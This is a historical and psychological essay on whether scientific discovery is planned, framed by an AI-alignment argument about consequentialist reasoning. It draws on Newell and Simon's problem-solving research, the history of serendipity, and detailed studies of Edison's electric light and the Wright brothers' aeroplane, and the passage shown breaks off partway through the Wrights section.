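# What the history and psychology of scientific discovery show about goal-directed planning

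## What planning means here and how to look for it in a discovery

Philosophers and historians have disagreed since the nineteenth century over how far people can plan scientific discovery, and the disagreement now bears on a debate about AI. Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*, argue that an AI system able to do novel science on a large scale, such as curing cancer, would have to pursue outcomes. Nobody can list the steps to a cure in advance, so the people who set the task can only describe what would count as success. The system must work out the steps itself and find new ones whenever it meets an obstacle. Baking a cake from exact instructions, their contrasting example, doesn't require this. Writers on AI use the term "consequentialist reasoning" for selecting actions by their predicted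 outcomes, which is distinct from the ethical theory of consequentialism. If novel science does require such reasoning, human scientists should have used it too, and the history of science should contain the evidence.

### Goals, horizons and subgoals

Goal-directed planning means choosing steps because they are predicted to help bring about a stated later outcome. A chemist who mixes two compounds out of curiosity is not planning in this sense, because no stated outcome guides the choice. Nor is a chemist who follows a purification routine out of habit, because habit involves no prediction. Planning does not require knowing every step at the start. Someone who knows the goal and the next two steps, and revises the steps after each setback, is still planning. Gillen and Barnett have this kind of behaviour in mind.

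The planning horizon is how far ahead, in steps or in time, a person looks when choosing the next step. A researcher with a distant goal, such as curing a disease within thirty years, may still have a short horizon and choose each experiment by what it will show that week. A subgoal is an intermediate result that someone seeks because they expect it to help them reach a further one. For example, a mathematician may try to prove a lemma to help prove a larger theorem.

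### Problem-solving as search

The best-known psychological account of how people get from a goal to a next step comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs and also studied people thinking aloud as they solved puzzles. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they say that stating a problem means supplying a test for whether something is a solution and a generator that produces candidates to test. They use this definition to answer a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can look for something they do not know, or recognise it once they have found it. Their answer is that the searcher needs to have the test beforehand, but not the solution.

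The candidates belong to a problem space, which is the set of situations the solver could reach, together with the moves (Newell and Simon call them "operators") that turn one situation into another. Solving the problem means finding a path from the starting situation to one that passes the test. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length. If every situation allows ten moves, a solver looking six moves ahead faces a million sequences. People and machines with limited resources therefore use heuristic search, in which rules of thumb cut down the options they try. Newell and Simon report that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while the programs of the time might explore a million. The grandmasters save effort mainly by considering very few moves at each point, and much less by looking fewer moves ahead.

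In hill-climbing, a simple rule of thumb, the solver accepts any change that improves the present result, without looking further ahead. Means-ends analysis is more demanding because the solver must compare the present state with the goal and choose a step that reduces the difference. If something blocks that step, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, explains the method with the Tower of Hanoi, and the smallest interesting version is enough to show how it works.

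Three disks are stacked on the left-hand peg in a row of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the right-hand peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The problem space contains 27 arrangements. The biggest difference from the goal is that the large disk is on the wrong peg, but the medium disk is on top of it, so the solver sets a subgoal of moving the medium disk to the middle peg. The small disk blocks that move, so the solver first moves the small disk to the right-hand peg, then the medium disk to the middle. The small disk is now where the large disk has to go, so the solver moves it onto the medium disk. The solver moves the large disk to the right-hand peg on the fourth move and finishes the puzzle in three more.

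A hill-climber who measured progress by the number of disks on the correct peg would never solve the puzzle. After two moves the small disk is already on that peg, no legal move raises the count, and the only way forward is to take the disk off again. The first move also makes sense only because of the fourth. A step that looks pointless or even harmful by itself, but that someone takes for the sake of a later one, is about the clearest sign of planning an observer could find.

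People reason this way in the laboratory. Anderson quotes a puzzle-solver thinking aloud while working backwards from the largest misplaced disk through a stack of subgoals. He also reports that the time people take before a move correlates strongly with the number of subgoals they must set first. But he finds that people are very reluctant to make moves that take them temporarily away from the goal, and says it would be wrong to claim that means-ends analysis organises all human problem-solving.

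The search account also needs care when applied to science because the Tower of Hanoi comes with a goal and a set of legal moves, while scientists often have to work out their own. Newell and Simon acknowledged that how a solver constructs a problem space was still a question for research. Anderson adds that people sometimes make progress by representing the problem differently or adding a new kind of move, and that these solutions tend to be considered more insightful. The search account therefore fits best when someone can state at the outset what would count as success. It is much less clear how well it fits a change of theory, in which the test of success may itself change.

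### Other sources of discovery

Planning has four main rivals as an explanation of discovery: intuition, serendipity, the cumulative work of a community, and new tools.

William Whewell made the classic case for intuition in 1840. He held that every discovery begins with a "happy thought" that no rule can produce and whose origin nobody can trace. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery* explains, he also held that such thoughts come only to a prepared mind. The chance fact was "only the spark which discharges a gun already loaded and pointed". The entry also distinguishes a narrow sense of "discovery", the moment of insight, from a broad one, the whole of a successful inquiry. Some disputes about planning probably arise because people use different senses of the word. There is no plan to find in the moment of insight itself, but there may be a good deal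 of planning in the years before and after it.

Serendipity is a valuable finding that nobody sought, noticed by someone able to see its worth. Horace Walpole introduced the word in 1754 for discoveries of things the discoverer was not looking for. The sociologist Robert Merton later thought this too narrow and wanted to include accidents that solve the problem a researcher is already working on. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, gathered 118 examples from Merton's archive and sorted them by what the researchers were looking for and what problem the finding solved. Charles Richet was measuring threshold doses of poisons when he found that he could make an animal hypersensitive to one, which began the study of anaphylaxis. Charles Goodyear had spent years trying to make rubber withstand heat when he found the solution by accident, after a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove. Wilhelm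 Röntgen was repeating and varying another physicist's experiments, with no particular problem to solve, when he noticed the glow that led him to X-rays. People have also applied the word to Paul Ehrlich's syphilis drug Salvarsan, the 606th preparation in a persistent search for a chemical that would kill pathogens selectively. The word seems to fit poorly there, since Ehrlich knew what he wanted and was surprised only by which compound worked.

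The third rival explanation gives the credit to the field rather than the individual. The historian Frederic Holmes reconstructed the careers of several experimenters in detail and concluded that none of them worked even for a day in isolation from the state of their field (quoted by Allan Franklin in a review for *American Scientist*, 2005). Krauss, in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, argues that discoveries are predominantly cumulative, because scientists have abandoned only about 1% of more than 750 major ones. This figure is good evidence that discoveries last, but weaker evidence about planning, because a result can last whether or not anyone aimed at it.

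Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, finds that all major discoveries required sophisticated methods or instruments, from statistical methods to particle accelerators. Because all major discoveries share this requirement, it cannot by itself explain why a particular one happened when it did. It also doesn't show whether the discoverer built the instrument for that purpose, which would make it part of the plan, or used one that already existed.

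All four can coexist with planning, because a project may be planned at one level and not at another. Richet planned his experiments but not their result. Goodyear had named the result he wanted years before an accident showed him how to achieve it. A field can advance without anyone directing it while each of its members plans carefully. Conversely, the Manhattan Project ran for three years to build a single device, but a chemist on it could do useful work while planning only a week ahead, because other people planned the rest. Asking only whether a discovery was planned will therefore usually give a confused answer.

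### Five questions for each case

It is more useful to break the matter into five questions and to put the same five to every case.

1. Did anyone name the result in advance, and how precisely? Gillen and Barnett give several examples of the large-scale science they have in mind, and the examples differ widely on this point. Anyone could write down what a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had to prove. Nobody who first saw microbes through a lens could have described modern microbiology, which is also on their list. A vague aim, such as understanding heredity, fits almost any result and so counts for little.

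2. How far ahead did the discoverers choose their steps? The best evidence is a step that had no use at the time except as preparation for a later one, like the small disk's first move.

3. How much of the plan survived? In 1948 the psychiatrist John Cade suspected that uric acid had a part in mania, and used a lithium salt of the acid to test the idea. In Yaqub's account the effect that followed came entirely from the lithium. Cade's goal survived and his theory did not. Replacing one route with another towards the same goal is what the claim about AI would lead one to expect, whereas replacing the goal once the result is in hand counts against it.

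4. What came from chance, tools or other people? This includes results that the discoverers borrowed from colleagues and instruments that somebody had built for another purpose.

5. Who or what held the plan: a person, a group or an institution? If only an institution held it, the case is weaker evidence about the thinking that any single scientist had to do.

### Hindsight in the sources

Answering these questions requires evidence of what people intended before they knew the outcome, and the most accessible sources provide it poorly. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work. He was not claiming that they misreport facts. Schickore (2008), in *Doing Science, Writing Science*, observes that scholars generally agree that what scientists do differs from what they later write that they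 did, but disagree about what follows from this.

Tidying research for publication can make it look more planned than it was, or less, so no single correction will fix both errors. *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories* (Kozlov and Stuart, 2024) describes the first error. Researchers rearrange the order of their experiments, and in their introductions they sometimes credit themselves with a "semi-fictional motivation" to answer the question that their data turned out to answer. Kozlov and Stuart find this tolerable as long as the core content stays factual, because researchers can only interpret results after they have them and a clean story helps the reader. Medawar complained of the second error. The conventional layout obliged researchers to present results as though facts had flowed into an empty mind, which concealed the expectations behind their choice of experiments.

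Scientists can also misremember how their discoveries happened. Eleven years after he mapped the genes of a virus, the geneticist Seymour Benzer wrote that the significance of one result was "obvious at once". When he and Holmes went through the laboratory records, they found that the events leading to the insight had taken 15 months. Franklin discusses this alongside the psychologist Howard Gruber's view that memory merges a series of similar experiences into the most powerful one. Sudden insights may still occur, and Holmes accepted that James Watson's idea about the structure of DNA came within a very short time. But a scientist's memory of a sudden insight is weak evidence that there was one, especially since scientists often cannot recall their reasoning even soon afterwards.

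Stories of lucky accidents need at least as much caution. Merton knew that many of the anecdotes people sent him were exaggerated, understated or legends. He wrote reminders in the margins to check them, but never managed to resolve most of these. Yaqub required only that his examples be plausible. That is reasonable for sorting accidents into types, but it means the stories of Richet, Goodyear and the others can illustrate what happens but cannot show how often.

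Notebooks, letters and recordings made in the laboratory deserve more weight than papers and memoirs, because they date from before the researchers knew how the work would end and could adjust their account of the plan to fit the result. Holmes (1990), in *Laboratory Notebooks*, used the daily records of the physiologist Claude Bernard and the biochemist Hans Krebs to argue that historians should follow how thought, observation and experiment interweave over time, and need not isolate single moments of insight. However, a notebook entry may record what someone did that day but not why, and a researcher writing to a financial backer has a motive to sound surer of the route than he is.

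## Edison's electric light, 1878 to 1882

When Thomas Edison took up electric lighting in September 1878, he wanted to replace gas lighting but did not yet know how. He was 31, already famous for the phonograph and his work on the telegraph, and ran a laboratory devoted to invention at Menlo Park, New Jersey. The staff kept dozens of notebooks, so historians can compare what the staff intended from month to month with what they later remembered.

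### A plan modelled on gas

Inventors of the time knew two ways to make light from electricity. One was the arc lamp, a continuous spark between two pieces of carbon. According to Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*, an arc lamp gave about 4,000 candlepower, while a gas jet gave ten or twenty. The other was the incandescent lamp, in which a current heats a thread or strip of material, the filament, until it glows. An incandescent lamp could be as mild as gaslight, but every filament inventors had tried melted or burned up.

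Edison saw a set of arc lamps in a Connecticut workshop, and a week later the New York *Sun* published his plan for lighting lower Manhattan. According to *conceiving the system*, from the Thomas A. Edison Papers, a 500-horsepower engine would drive fifteen or twenty generators, and mains under the streets would carry the current. Wires would run through the existing gas pipes to lamps in converted gas fittings, and customers would pay by meter. Edison later described his task as making apparatus "each adapted for use with every other, and all forming a comprehensive system", a line that Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron* takes from the historian Thomas Hughes. The newspaper report is better evidence of a plan than this later description because it dates from the start of the work.

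Edison expected little trouble from the lamp. He used platinum, which does not burn but melts if it gets too hot, so he designed regulators to cut off the current before it melted, much like the switches in his telegraphs. He announced that he would solve everything within weeks. His staff built dozens of regulators, but the lamps flickered, melted or shone too faintly. Edison had not yet looked closely at earlier work on incandescent lamps or planned the rest of the system in any detail. In November 1878 he hired a young physicist, Francis Upton, partly because some of his financial backers pressed him to. The staff then read old patents, analysed rival lamps and subscribed to the gas industry's journals. In *Notebook #12* (1878–1879), Upton and Charles Batchelor, Edison's closest assistant, compared the cost of distributing electricity with that of gas. Edison had his goal from the first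 week, but most of the careful planning came after his first approach had failed.

### From the price of copper to the lamp

Edison wanted customers to turn each lamp on and off without affecting the others, as they could with gas. Lamps in series, strung one after another along a single wire, do not allow this, because switching one off breaks the circuit for all of them. He therefore needed a parallel circuit, in which each lamp connects separately across two main wires. Those wires must carry the combined current of all the lamps, and they lose some of the energy as heat. Thicker wires lose less, but they need more copper, which was expensive.

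The power a lamp uses equals the square of the current multiplied by the lamp's resistance, or P = I²R. The same rule gives the power wasted in the wires. In a *Notebook Entry* in the Thomas A. Edison Papers, Upton gave a figure of an eighth of a horsepower (93 watts) for each of the Menlo Park lamps of September 1880, or roughly 100 watts. At 100 watts, a lamp with a 1-ohm filament needs 10 amperes, because 10² × 1 = 100. A lamp with a 100-ohm filament needs only 1 ampere, at ten times the voltage.

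| For one 100-watt lamp | 1-ohm filament | 100-ohm filament |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 amperes | 1 ampere |
| Voltage across the lamp | 10 volts | 100 volts |
| Power wasted in a line of 0.1 ohm | 10 watts | 0.1 watt |
| Line resistance that wastes 10 watts | 0.1 ohm | 10 ohms |
| Copper needed for that line, at equal length | 100 units | 1 unit |

The last row follows from the one above it, because a wire of a given length needs a hundred times the cross-section to have a hundredth of the resistance. Adding lamps does not change this ratio. A thousand 1-ohm lamps would draw 10,000 amperes and a thousand 100-ohm lamps would draw 1,000, and each line would need a thousand times as much copper as it would for one lamp. Edison could not make copper cheaper, but he could try to make a high-resistance filament, and that became his subgoal.

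Sources differ on when he realized this. Invention & Technology puts it at the end of 1878, when the staff were examining rival lamps. The Thomas A. Edison Papers find that he preferred high-resistance lamps for parallel circuits as early as November 1877, but consider it unclear when he understood the saving. The laboratory had certainly understood it by 28 November 1878, when Batchelor wrote in a *Notebook Entry* that a rival lamp made by William Sawyer and Albon Man would need "enormous large conductors". His sketch gives the lamp's resistance as 1 ohm. Whichever date is right, the laboratory knew what resistance it wanted well before it had a durable filament that provided it.

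The subgoal of high resistance made a durable lamp harder to build. A short piece of platinum has a low resistance, so the staff had to wind long spirals of very thin wire, and these broke when they glowed. When investors insisted on seeing the work in 1879, the staff made low-resistance lamps for them, which lasted a few hours at best. Someone who judged each change only by how long the lamp burned would have kept the low-resistance design. Edison kept working on the high-resistance one, and by that summer the laboratory had also built a generator for a high-voltage system, although it had no durable lamp to run on it. Both decisions make sense only as preparation for the system he had yet to build.

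### The search for a filament

Edison worked out what to do about platinum partly by observing it. Early in 1879 he stopped building one prototype after another and studied heated wires under a microscope. The historian Paul Israel, who directs the Edison Papers, writes in Constituting America's *November 4, 1879* that the metal seemed to absorb gases as it heated. This suggested that the problem lay more in the metal's surroundings than in its composition. Edison therefore enclosed the wire in a better vacuum, with the help of an experienced glassblower, and by the end of the summer he no longer needed the regulators.

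Platinum still cost too much and did not give the resistance Edison needed. He wrote to mining districts and American ambassadors in search of new supplies, and his chemists tested the ores that arrived, but they found no cheap source.

Better vacuum pumps had meanwhile made carbon practical again. Carbon has a very high melting point but burns in air, and earlier inventors had failed to protect it. Edison had improved the pumps for the sake of platinum, so he had not planned this benefit. The form of carbon he first tried that autumn was also unplanned. The laboratory collected lampblack, a kind of soot, to make telephone parts, and Edison noticed that it could be rolled into a wire and perhaps coiled like platinum. According to the first newspaper account, quoted by the Thomas A. Edison Papers, the idea came to him one night while he was absently rolling a piece between his fingers. The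 story may be embellished, but the telephone work explains why the material was at hand. Batchelor then spent two weeks trying to make spirals from it, without success.

Thread was easier to handle. In the early hours of 22 October 1879, Batchelor's group tested a piece of carbonised cotton thread, whose resistance rose from 113 to 140 ohms. It burned for 13½ hours. The staff then raised the current until it shone as brightly as three gas jets, and the bulb overheated and cracked about an hour later. Edison's admirers later celebrated a lamp that burned for forty hours, but *Invention & Technology* reports that there is no record of it in the laboratory's papers. The notebooks include another thread lamp that held steady for only two or three hours, which Upton described in a *Technical Note* of 22 October 1879.

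In a second entry that day, Upton calculated the voltage that a 100-ohm lamp would need and compared the cost of the system with that of gas. At eight lamps to the horsepower, the formula gives about 97 volts. The staff had found by trial that thread would work, but they already had a figure to judge it against.

Carbonised thread was not new either. According to American Heritage's *1879 let there be light*, Joseph Swan had patented a lamp with a carbonised paper filament in Britain in 1860 and was getting excellent results with thread by the late 1870s. Edison's advantage was largely that he fitted the lamp to an affordable system. Israel, a specialist in Edison, considers him "virtually alone" in understanding how to distribute electricity economically, but confirming this would require a comparable study of his rivals.

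After the thread lamp, the search became much more like the popular picture of it. On 27 October Batchelor listed twenty items he had carbonised, including woods, papers, cork, coconut hair and fishing line. By mid-November the staff preferred cardboard cut into a horseshoe, and Edison used it for the public demonstrations at New Year. But cardboard did not last well enough to sell. Under a microscope its fibres lay in dense clumps with gaps between them, so Edison concluded that he needed a plant with long, parallel fibres. The Thomas A. Edison Papers report that he set a chemist, Otto Moses, to study the scientific literature on carbon, and that the experiments soon narrowed to grasses and canes.

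Bamboo was one of these. Flammer's *Notebook Entry* from July 1880 records eight lamps, numbered 1253 to 1260. He made two with bamboo from the top of a fan, three with bast (a plant fibre), and one each with rye straw, palmetto and paper. The serial numbers suggest that the laboratory made well over a thousand experimental lamps, but these eight used only five materials, so counting lamps greatly overstates how many substances it tried. The records cited here document dozens of substances at most, rather than the thousands of legend.

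Francis Jehl, a laboratory assistant, later recalled that Edison happened to notice the fan beside his microscope and cut a piece from its rim. The notebook confirms that Edison used a fan, but not that he noticed it by chance. A colleague's journal for 7 July mentions that a collection of bamboo had just arrived, and the Papers' editors consider Edison's reason for trying bamboo uncertain. Even if Jehl was right, Edison was already looking for parallel fibres when he picked up the fan.

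In his September 1880 entry, Upton put the lamps' average life at 600 hours. He calculated that over that time 10,000 lamps would bring in $45,000 and cost $18,500, including power and the lamps themselves. On 1 December, Batchelor made bamboo the laboratory's standard filament in a *Notebook Entry*, with exact dimensions and a cold resistance below 400 ohms.

### From the lamp to Pearl Street

By then the lamp was only one of many jobs. Functional decomposition, which means dividing a device into functions and solving them separately, also let Edison divide the work among people. Israel puts the staff at twelve or fifteen before 1880 and as many as sixty during that year. Wilson Howell developed insulation for the underground wires. Charles Clarke supervised a 100-horsepower generator coupled directly to its steam engine. Upton took charge of a lamp factory. In the spring and summer of 1880,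 the staff built a full-scale model of the underground system at Menlo Park to test the components and find out what they would cost.

Making even a single test lamp took several people. Jehl's 1936 memoir, excerpted in the National Park Service's *Beehives of Invention*, divides the job into ten steps. Edison prepared and carbonised the filament, Ludwig Boehm blew the glass, Batchelor mounted the filament, and Jehl pumped out the air. Batchelor sometimes spent two or three days mounting a filament, only for it to break. Because each trial was so slow, the staff had good reason to narrow down the candidates before testing them.

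The central station on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan opened on 4 September 1882, almost exactly four years after Edison started. Israel estimates that research and development had cost more than $200,000 by the spring of 1881, and that the station cost another $500,000. Edison had kept the goal and the gas model from the first month, but had abandoned the regulators, the platinum, the spirals and the generators bought from other makers.

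### Planner or tinkerer

Invention & Technology describes two popular images of Edison, neither of which fits his notebooks well. In one he is a dogged hunter who tried substance after substance until something glowed. In the other he is a modern research manager who had a vision of the whole system and left the technical details to educated staff. Edison wanted a resistance of 100 ohms, which the hunter would have had no reason to seek. He also spent his first months on regulators that didn't work and carbonised the filaments himself, which the manager would not have done. Robert Friedel and Paul Israel reconstructed the project stage by stage in a book, and American Heritage's *Edison's Electric Light*, a short review of it, describes wild overconfidence followed by months of groping.

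Some later writers overstated Upton's part by treating him as the key man because he knew advanced physics. Invention & Technology points out that the light did not depend on the latest physics. A Thomas A. Edison Papers catalogue note on a *Technical Note* of December 1878 links some of Upton's calculations to questions about high- and low-resistance lamps that Edison had first given him. Edison seems to have been responsible for the overall plan, while Upton did the calculations for it and Batchelor did much of the bench work.

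The historian Bernard Carlson and the psychologist Michael Gorman used Edison's telephone notebooks to study how he chose his next step. They arranged hundreds of his sketches chronologically and drew arrows from each to the ones it had prompted. In *Using the Past to Encourage Innovation*, Carlson reports that Edison generally worked from the bottom up, handling familiar mechanisms until a general idea emerged, and often changed several things at once. Alexander Graham Bell more often started with an idea and tested it. Carlson adds that an inventor absorbed in the work may think only about how to get to the next version, and may revise the final goal along the way.

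Edison's work on the light shows some of the same habits as his work on the telephone. He took the regulator from the telegraph and the lampblack from the telephone, and neither choice required much foresight. He planned far ahead for the system but much less far ahead for the filament. He worked back from the prices of gas and copper to a requirement for the lamp, then used trial and error to meet it. The case is therefore good evidence that reaching a distant, specified outcome takes planning. It is weaker evidence about science, because Edison already knew from gas lighting what success would look like and needed no new theory to achieve it.

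### The Edison effect

The same lamps also produced an effect that Edison was not looking for. Carbon from the filament blackened the inside of the bulbs, except for a clear line beside the leg of the filament connected to the positive side of the circuit. That leg appeared to shield the glass from particles flying off the other one. The Thomas A. Edison Papers date his first description of this "electric carrying" to 1880. He treated it largely as a fault. The editors presume that Batchelor's limit of 400 ohms was meant to reduce it. They think that the plates Edison drew inside his filaments in a *Technical Note* of March 8th, 1883, were probably meant to prevent it.

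Later in 1883, Edison put a wire or plate inside the bulb and found that current flowed through the vacuum when he connected it to the positive side of the circuit, but not when he connected it to the negative side. In modern terms, the hot filament gives off electrons and a positive plate attracts them. Edison patented the effect as a way of regulating generators, but Bowen reports in *The Edison Effect* (1951) that this did not succeed, perhaps because the vacuum was too poor. Edison then dropped the work. In a statement published in Sharp's *The Edison Effect and its Modern Applications* (1922), he explained that he had been overworked introducing his lighting system and had no time to continue.

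Others developed it much further. J. J. Thomson showed in 1897 that the current consisted of electrons. In 1904 John Ambrose Fleming, a former adviser to Edison's London company, used a lamp of this kind to detect radio signals. Two years later Lee de Forest added a grid that let it amplify them, and electronics grew from these devices.

Edison's commitment to the lighting system probably kept him from a share in this, but it is hard to say how large. He gave his explanation 38 years after the event. Bowen observes that nobody had a use for the effect until radio. The British engineer William Preece studied Edison's lamps in 1884 and named the effect, but according to Fleming he also let the matter drop. The demands of the lighting business are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

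## The Wright brothers' aeroplane, 1899 to 1903

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made and sold bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, started working on flight in 1899, a century after serious work on it began. Like Edison, they knew from the start what success would look like. So did dozens of other inventors, many of whom recorded what they built and how far it flew, so we can compare different ways of pursuing the same goal.

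### A century without improvement

In 1799 Sir George Cayley described an aircraft with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion. By 1909 several inventors were flying practical aeroplanes. *The Invention of the Airplane* (Bradshaw and Lienert, 1991) plots how far 85 gliders and powered machines from this period flew. The Wrights improved quickly and were flying 24 miles by 1905. Other inventors tested 39 machines up to 1906, and only four flew further than 300 feet. *Invention and Artificial Intelligence* (Bradshaw, 2005) fits a trend line to other inventors' flights up to December 1905, and the line slopes slightly downwards.

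Bradshaw and Lienert treat invention as a search through a space of designs, much as Newell and Simon treated problem-solving. An inventor had to choose features such as the number of wings, their arrangement, curvature and span, and the position of the tail. Multiplying the options that early inventors tried for nine such features gives 12,960,000 designs. The figure is only illustrative, since it includes impossible combinations (such as a monoplane with eighty wings) and leaves out engines and controls. Still, nobody could build more than a tiny fraction of the possible designs.

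Bradshaw describes four heuristics that inventors used to choose among designs. Some copied a complete design from nature, such as a bird, bat or beetle, and others copied another inventor. They then revised the design by adding more of something or by making small changes. An English inventor named Phillips built a machine with about 196 wing surfaces, not realising that turbulence from the front ones would spoil the airflow over those behind. Ernest Archdeacon started with a crude copy of a Wright machine and changed it step by step until it had elliptical wings, which perform particularly badly.

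Making small changes, a form of hill-climbing, sometimes worked for a while. In 1896 the engineer Octave Chanute built a glider with six pairs of movable wings. He began with all six at the front, which made it top-heavy, and after many trials settled on five pairs in front and one behind. The glider flew 82 feet in this form, and 188 feet after he added a surface like an umbrella above the wings.

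Hill-climbing usually failed in early aviation because a test flight did not show the inventor what was at fault. How far and how long a glider flew depended on its lift, drag and weight distribution, as well as the pilot and the wind, so a problem with any of these could cut a flight short. According to Mississippi State University's *The Design and Test Strategy of Invention*, inventors often removed the good features of a design and kept the bad ones, so early models flew better than their successors.

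Inventors made progress in those hundred years, even though the trend in distance was flat. Cayley had separated lift from propulsion, the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had published tables of the lift of curved wings, and Chanute had introduced a strong biplane with trussing borrowed from bridges. The Wrights used all of this work.

### Control first

Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution on 30 May 1899 that flight was "only a question of knowledge and skill", in a letter reproduced in *Information, Please*. A year later, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900) described his plan for acquiring the skill. Lilienthal, who died in a gliding accident in 1896, had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. Wilbur proposed to hang a glider from a 150-foot tower by a counterbalanced rope, so that he could practise for hours at a time. The brothers had not yet built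 a full-sized machine, and on 1 June Wilbur told Chanute that he was still trying to settle on a general plan and find a suitable place.

In a 1901 lecture, included in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wilbur divided the difficulties of flight into three classes: the wings, the power, and balancing and steering. He thought others had already partly solved the first two. A steam-powered machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground in the 1890s, but its operators could not control it. Once someone solved balancing and steering, he said, "all other difficulties are of minor importance". He was right that control was essential, but wings and propellers turned out to be much harder than he expected.

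Most designers wanted an aircraft that would right itself, and they commonly set the wings in a shallow V for this purpose. The Wrights thought such a machine would rock in gusty wind, so they decided to build one with no tendency to right itself and give the operator a way to balance it. Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his body. In a 1908 account, the brothers object that this could never work for large machines, because the disturbing forces grow with the size of the wings and the operator's weight does not. If that was their original reason, it is a good example of rejecting something that works now for the sake of a later step. But Wilbur's 1900 letter gives a different reason, that birds use more energetic methods, and his 1901 lecture says only that body-shifting seemed too slow and weak. The brothers may have thought of the argument about size later.

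Their alternative was wing warping. If one side of the aircraft dropped, the operator would twist the wings so that the low side met the air at a larger angle and the high side at a smaller one. The difference in lift would level the aircraft. The difficulty was making wings that could twist but were otherwise stiff.

According to the Library of Congress's *The Wrights*, Wilbur found the solution while absent-mindedly twisting a bicycle tube box, when he saw that the wings must twist too. But Orville, in a passage quoted by the design researchers Koskela and Kroll, says that the brothers had already been discussing the principle for several months and that the box only suggested a better mechanism. Wilbur's 1900 letter links the principle to watching buzzards twist their wingtips, while Orville later said that they had used birds only to check ideas they already had. On either account, Wilbur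 was looking for a way to vary the angle of the wings when he picked up the box, so this was serendipity only in Merton's broader sense.

In 1899 the brothers tested warping on a biplane kite with a five-foot span. It worked, and they went on to a full-sized glider.

### The missing lift

In Bradshaw's simple example, an 80-kilo pilot and a 45-kilo glider need wings that produce 125 kilos of lift. A designer who knows this figure can stop looking once a wing is good enough, and can tell when a wing has failed.

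The Wrights calculated lift by multiplying four quantities: a coefficient for the pressure of air on a flat plate facing the wind, the wing area, the square of the wind speed, and a ratio from Lilienthal's table for the shape and angle of the wing. For their first glider, in 1900, they wanted 200 square feet of wing but could only get material for 165. According to the tables, this would carry a man in a 21-mile-an-hour wind with the wings tilted at 3 degrees. They took the glider to Kitty Hawk, a windy settlement on the North Carolina coast, to fly it as a kite with a man aboard, a simpler plan than Wilbur's earlier one of using a tower. To carry a man, it needed a wind of about 25 miles an hour and an angle of nearly 20 degrees. They had hoped for hours of practice but got only about two minutes of gliding.

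They thought of three possible causes. The wings might be too flat, the cloth might leak air, or Lilienthal's tables might be wrong. For the 1901 glider they adopted the curvature on which Lilienthal had based his table and increased the area to 308 square feet. The glider weighed 100 pounds, or 240 with its operator. Wilbur's figures for a 17-mile-an-hour wind give

0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 = 243 pounds,

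which is just enough. In fact a 17-mile wind would not lift even the empty glider at that angle. The brothers made two small test surfaces, one airtight and one not, and found no difference in lift, which ruled out the cloth.

In his lecture, Wilbur estimated that the brothers' wind gauge had read nearly 15% too high, that the pressure coefficient was at least 20% too large, and that Lilienthal's ratio was nearly 50% greater than their own latest measurements indicated. Correcting these values in the same formula accounts for most of the shortfall.

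| | Design figure | With Wilbur's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure coefficient | 0.005 | about 0.0042 |
| Wing area | 308 sq ft | 308 sq ft |
| Wind speed | 17 mph | about 14.8 mph |
| Ratio for the wing at 3 degrees | 0.545 | about 0.36 |
| Lift | 243 lb | about 102 lb |

Wilbur estimated the actual lift at about 80 pounds, barely a third of the calculated amount. He thought placing one wing above the other had also reduced the lift.

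The 1901 glider was a success by the standards of the time. It made a free flight of 389 feet, and Chanute assured the brothers that their results were better than anyone else's. An inventor who judged a machine by how far it flew would have had good reason to keep adjusting this one, but the Wrights were discouraged because its performance fell far short of their calculations. Bradshaw and Lienert report that Wilbur told Orville on the way home that man would not fly for fifty years.

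### The wind tunnel

Between September and November, the brothers built three instruments for measuring the lift of small model wings instead of building another glider. The first was a balance wheel mounted on a bicycle, and the other two were wind tunnels. They measured about fifty wings in three weeks with the second tunnel. Wright and Wright say that they tabulated each wing at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5, which comes to more than 900 measurements. Bradshaw puts the number of wing shapes at between 80 and 200, probably because he includes the preliminary tests that the brothers also mention.

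A square plate seemed to receive more pressure at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, a result so odd that the brothers doubted their measurements. To check it, they made a weathervane with two flat plates set at 80 degrees to each other, so that each plate stood at 40 degrees when the vane pointed straight into the wind. If their tables were right, a small disturbance that put one plate at 39 degrees and the other at 41 would increase the pressure on the first, and the vane would swing further round until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees. When they tested the vane, it swung as the tables predicted.

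The brothers had almost no theory with which to predict the best wing, so they searched by trial in the tunnel, much as Edison's staff did with filaments. But each trial now tested the wing alone. They found that long, narrow wings did better than short, broad ones, and that a wing whose highest point was near the front edge was easier to balance.

Testing parts separately also reduces the number of tests. Suppose an inventor has fifty candidates each for the wing, the propeller and the control system. These can be combined into 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 aircraft designs, but testing each part separately takes only 150 trials. Bradshaw points out that each bad wing the Wrights found let them rule out tens or hundreds of thousands of designs. This reduction depends on the parts not affecting one another much.

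The wind tunnel work is the clearest sign of planning in this case. The brothers set aside a nearly record-breaking glider to take measurements that were useful to them mainly for designing a later one. But they had not planned this work from the start. They say they took up flying as a sport and "reluctantly entered upon the scientific side of it", then found the work fascinating for its own sake.

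### What the separate tests missed

The brothers learned in flight that the parts of an aeroplane affect one another. Their kite tests had led them to expect that the wing they twisted to a larger angle would rise. In free flight in 1901, that wing sometimes dropped instead, and the glider turned the wrong way. The larger angle increased drag as well as lift, and the extra drag slowed the wing so much that it lost more lift than the larger angle had added.

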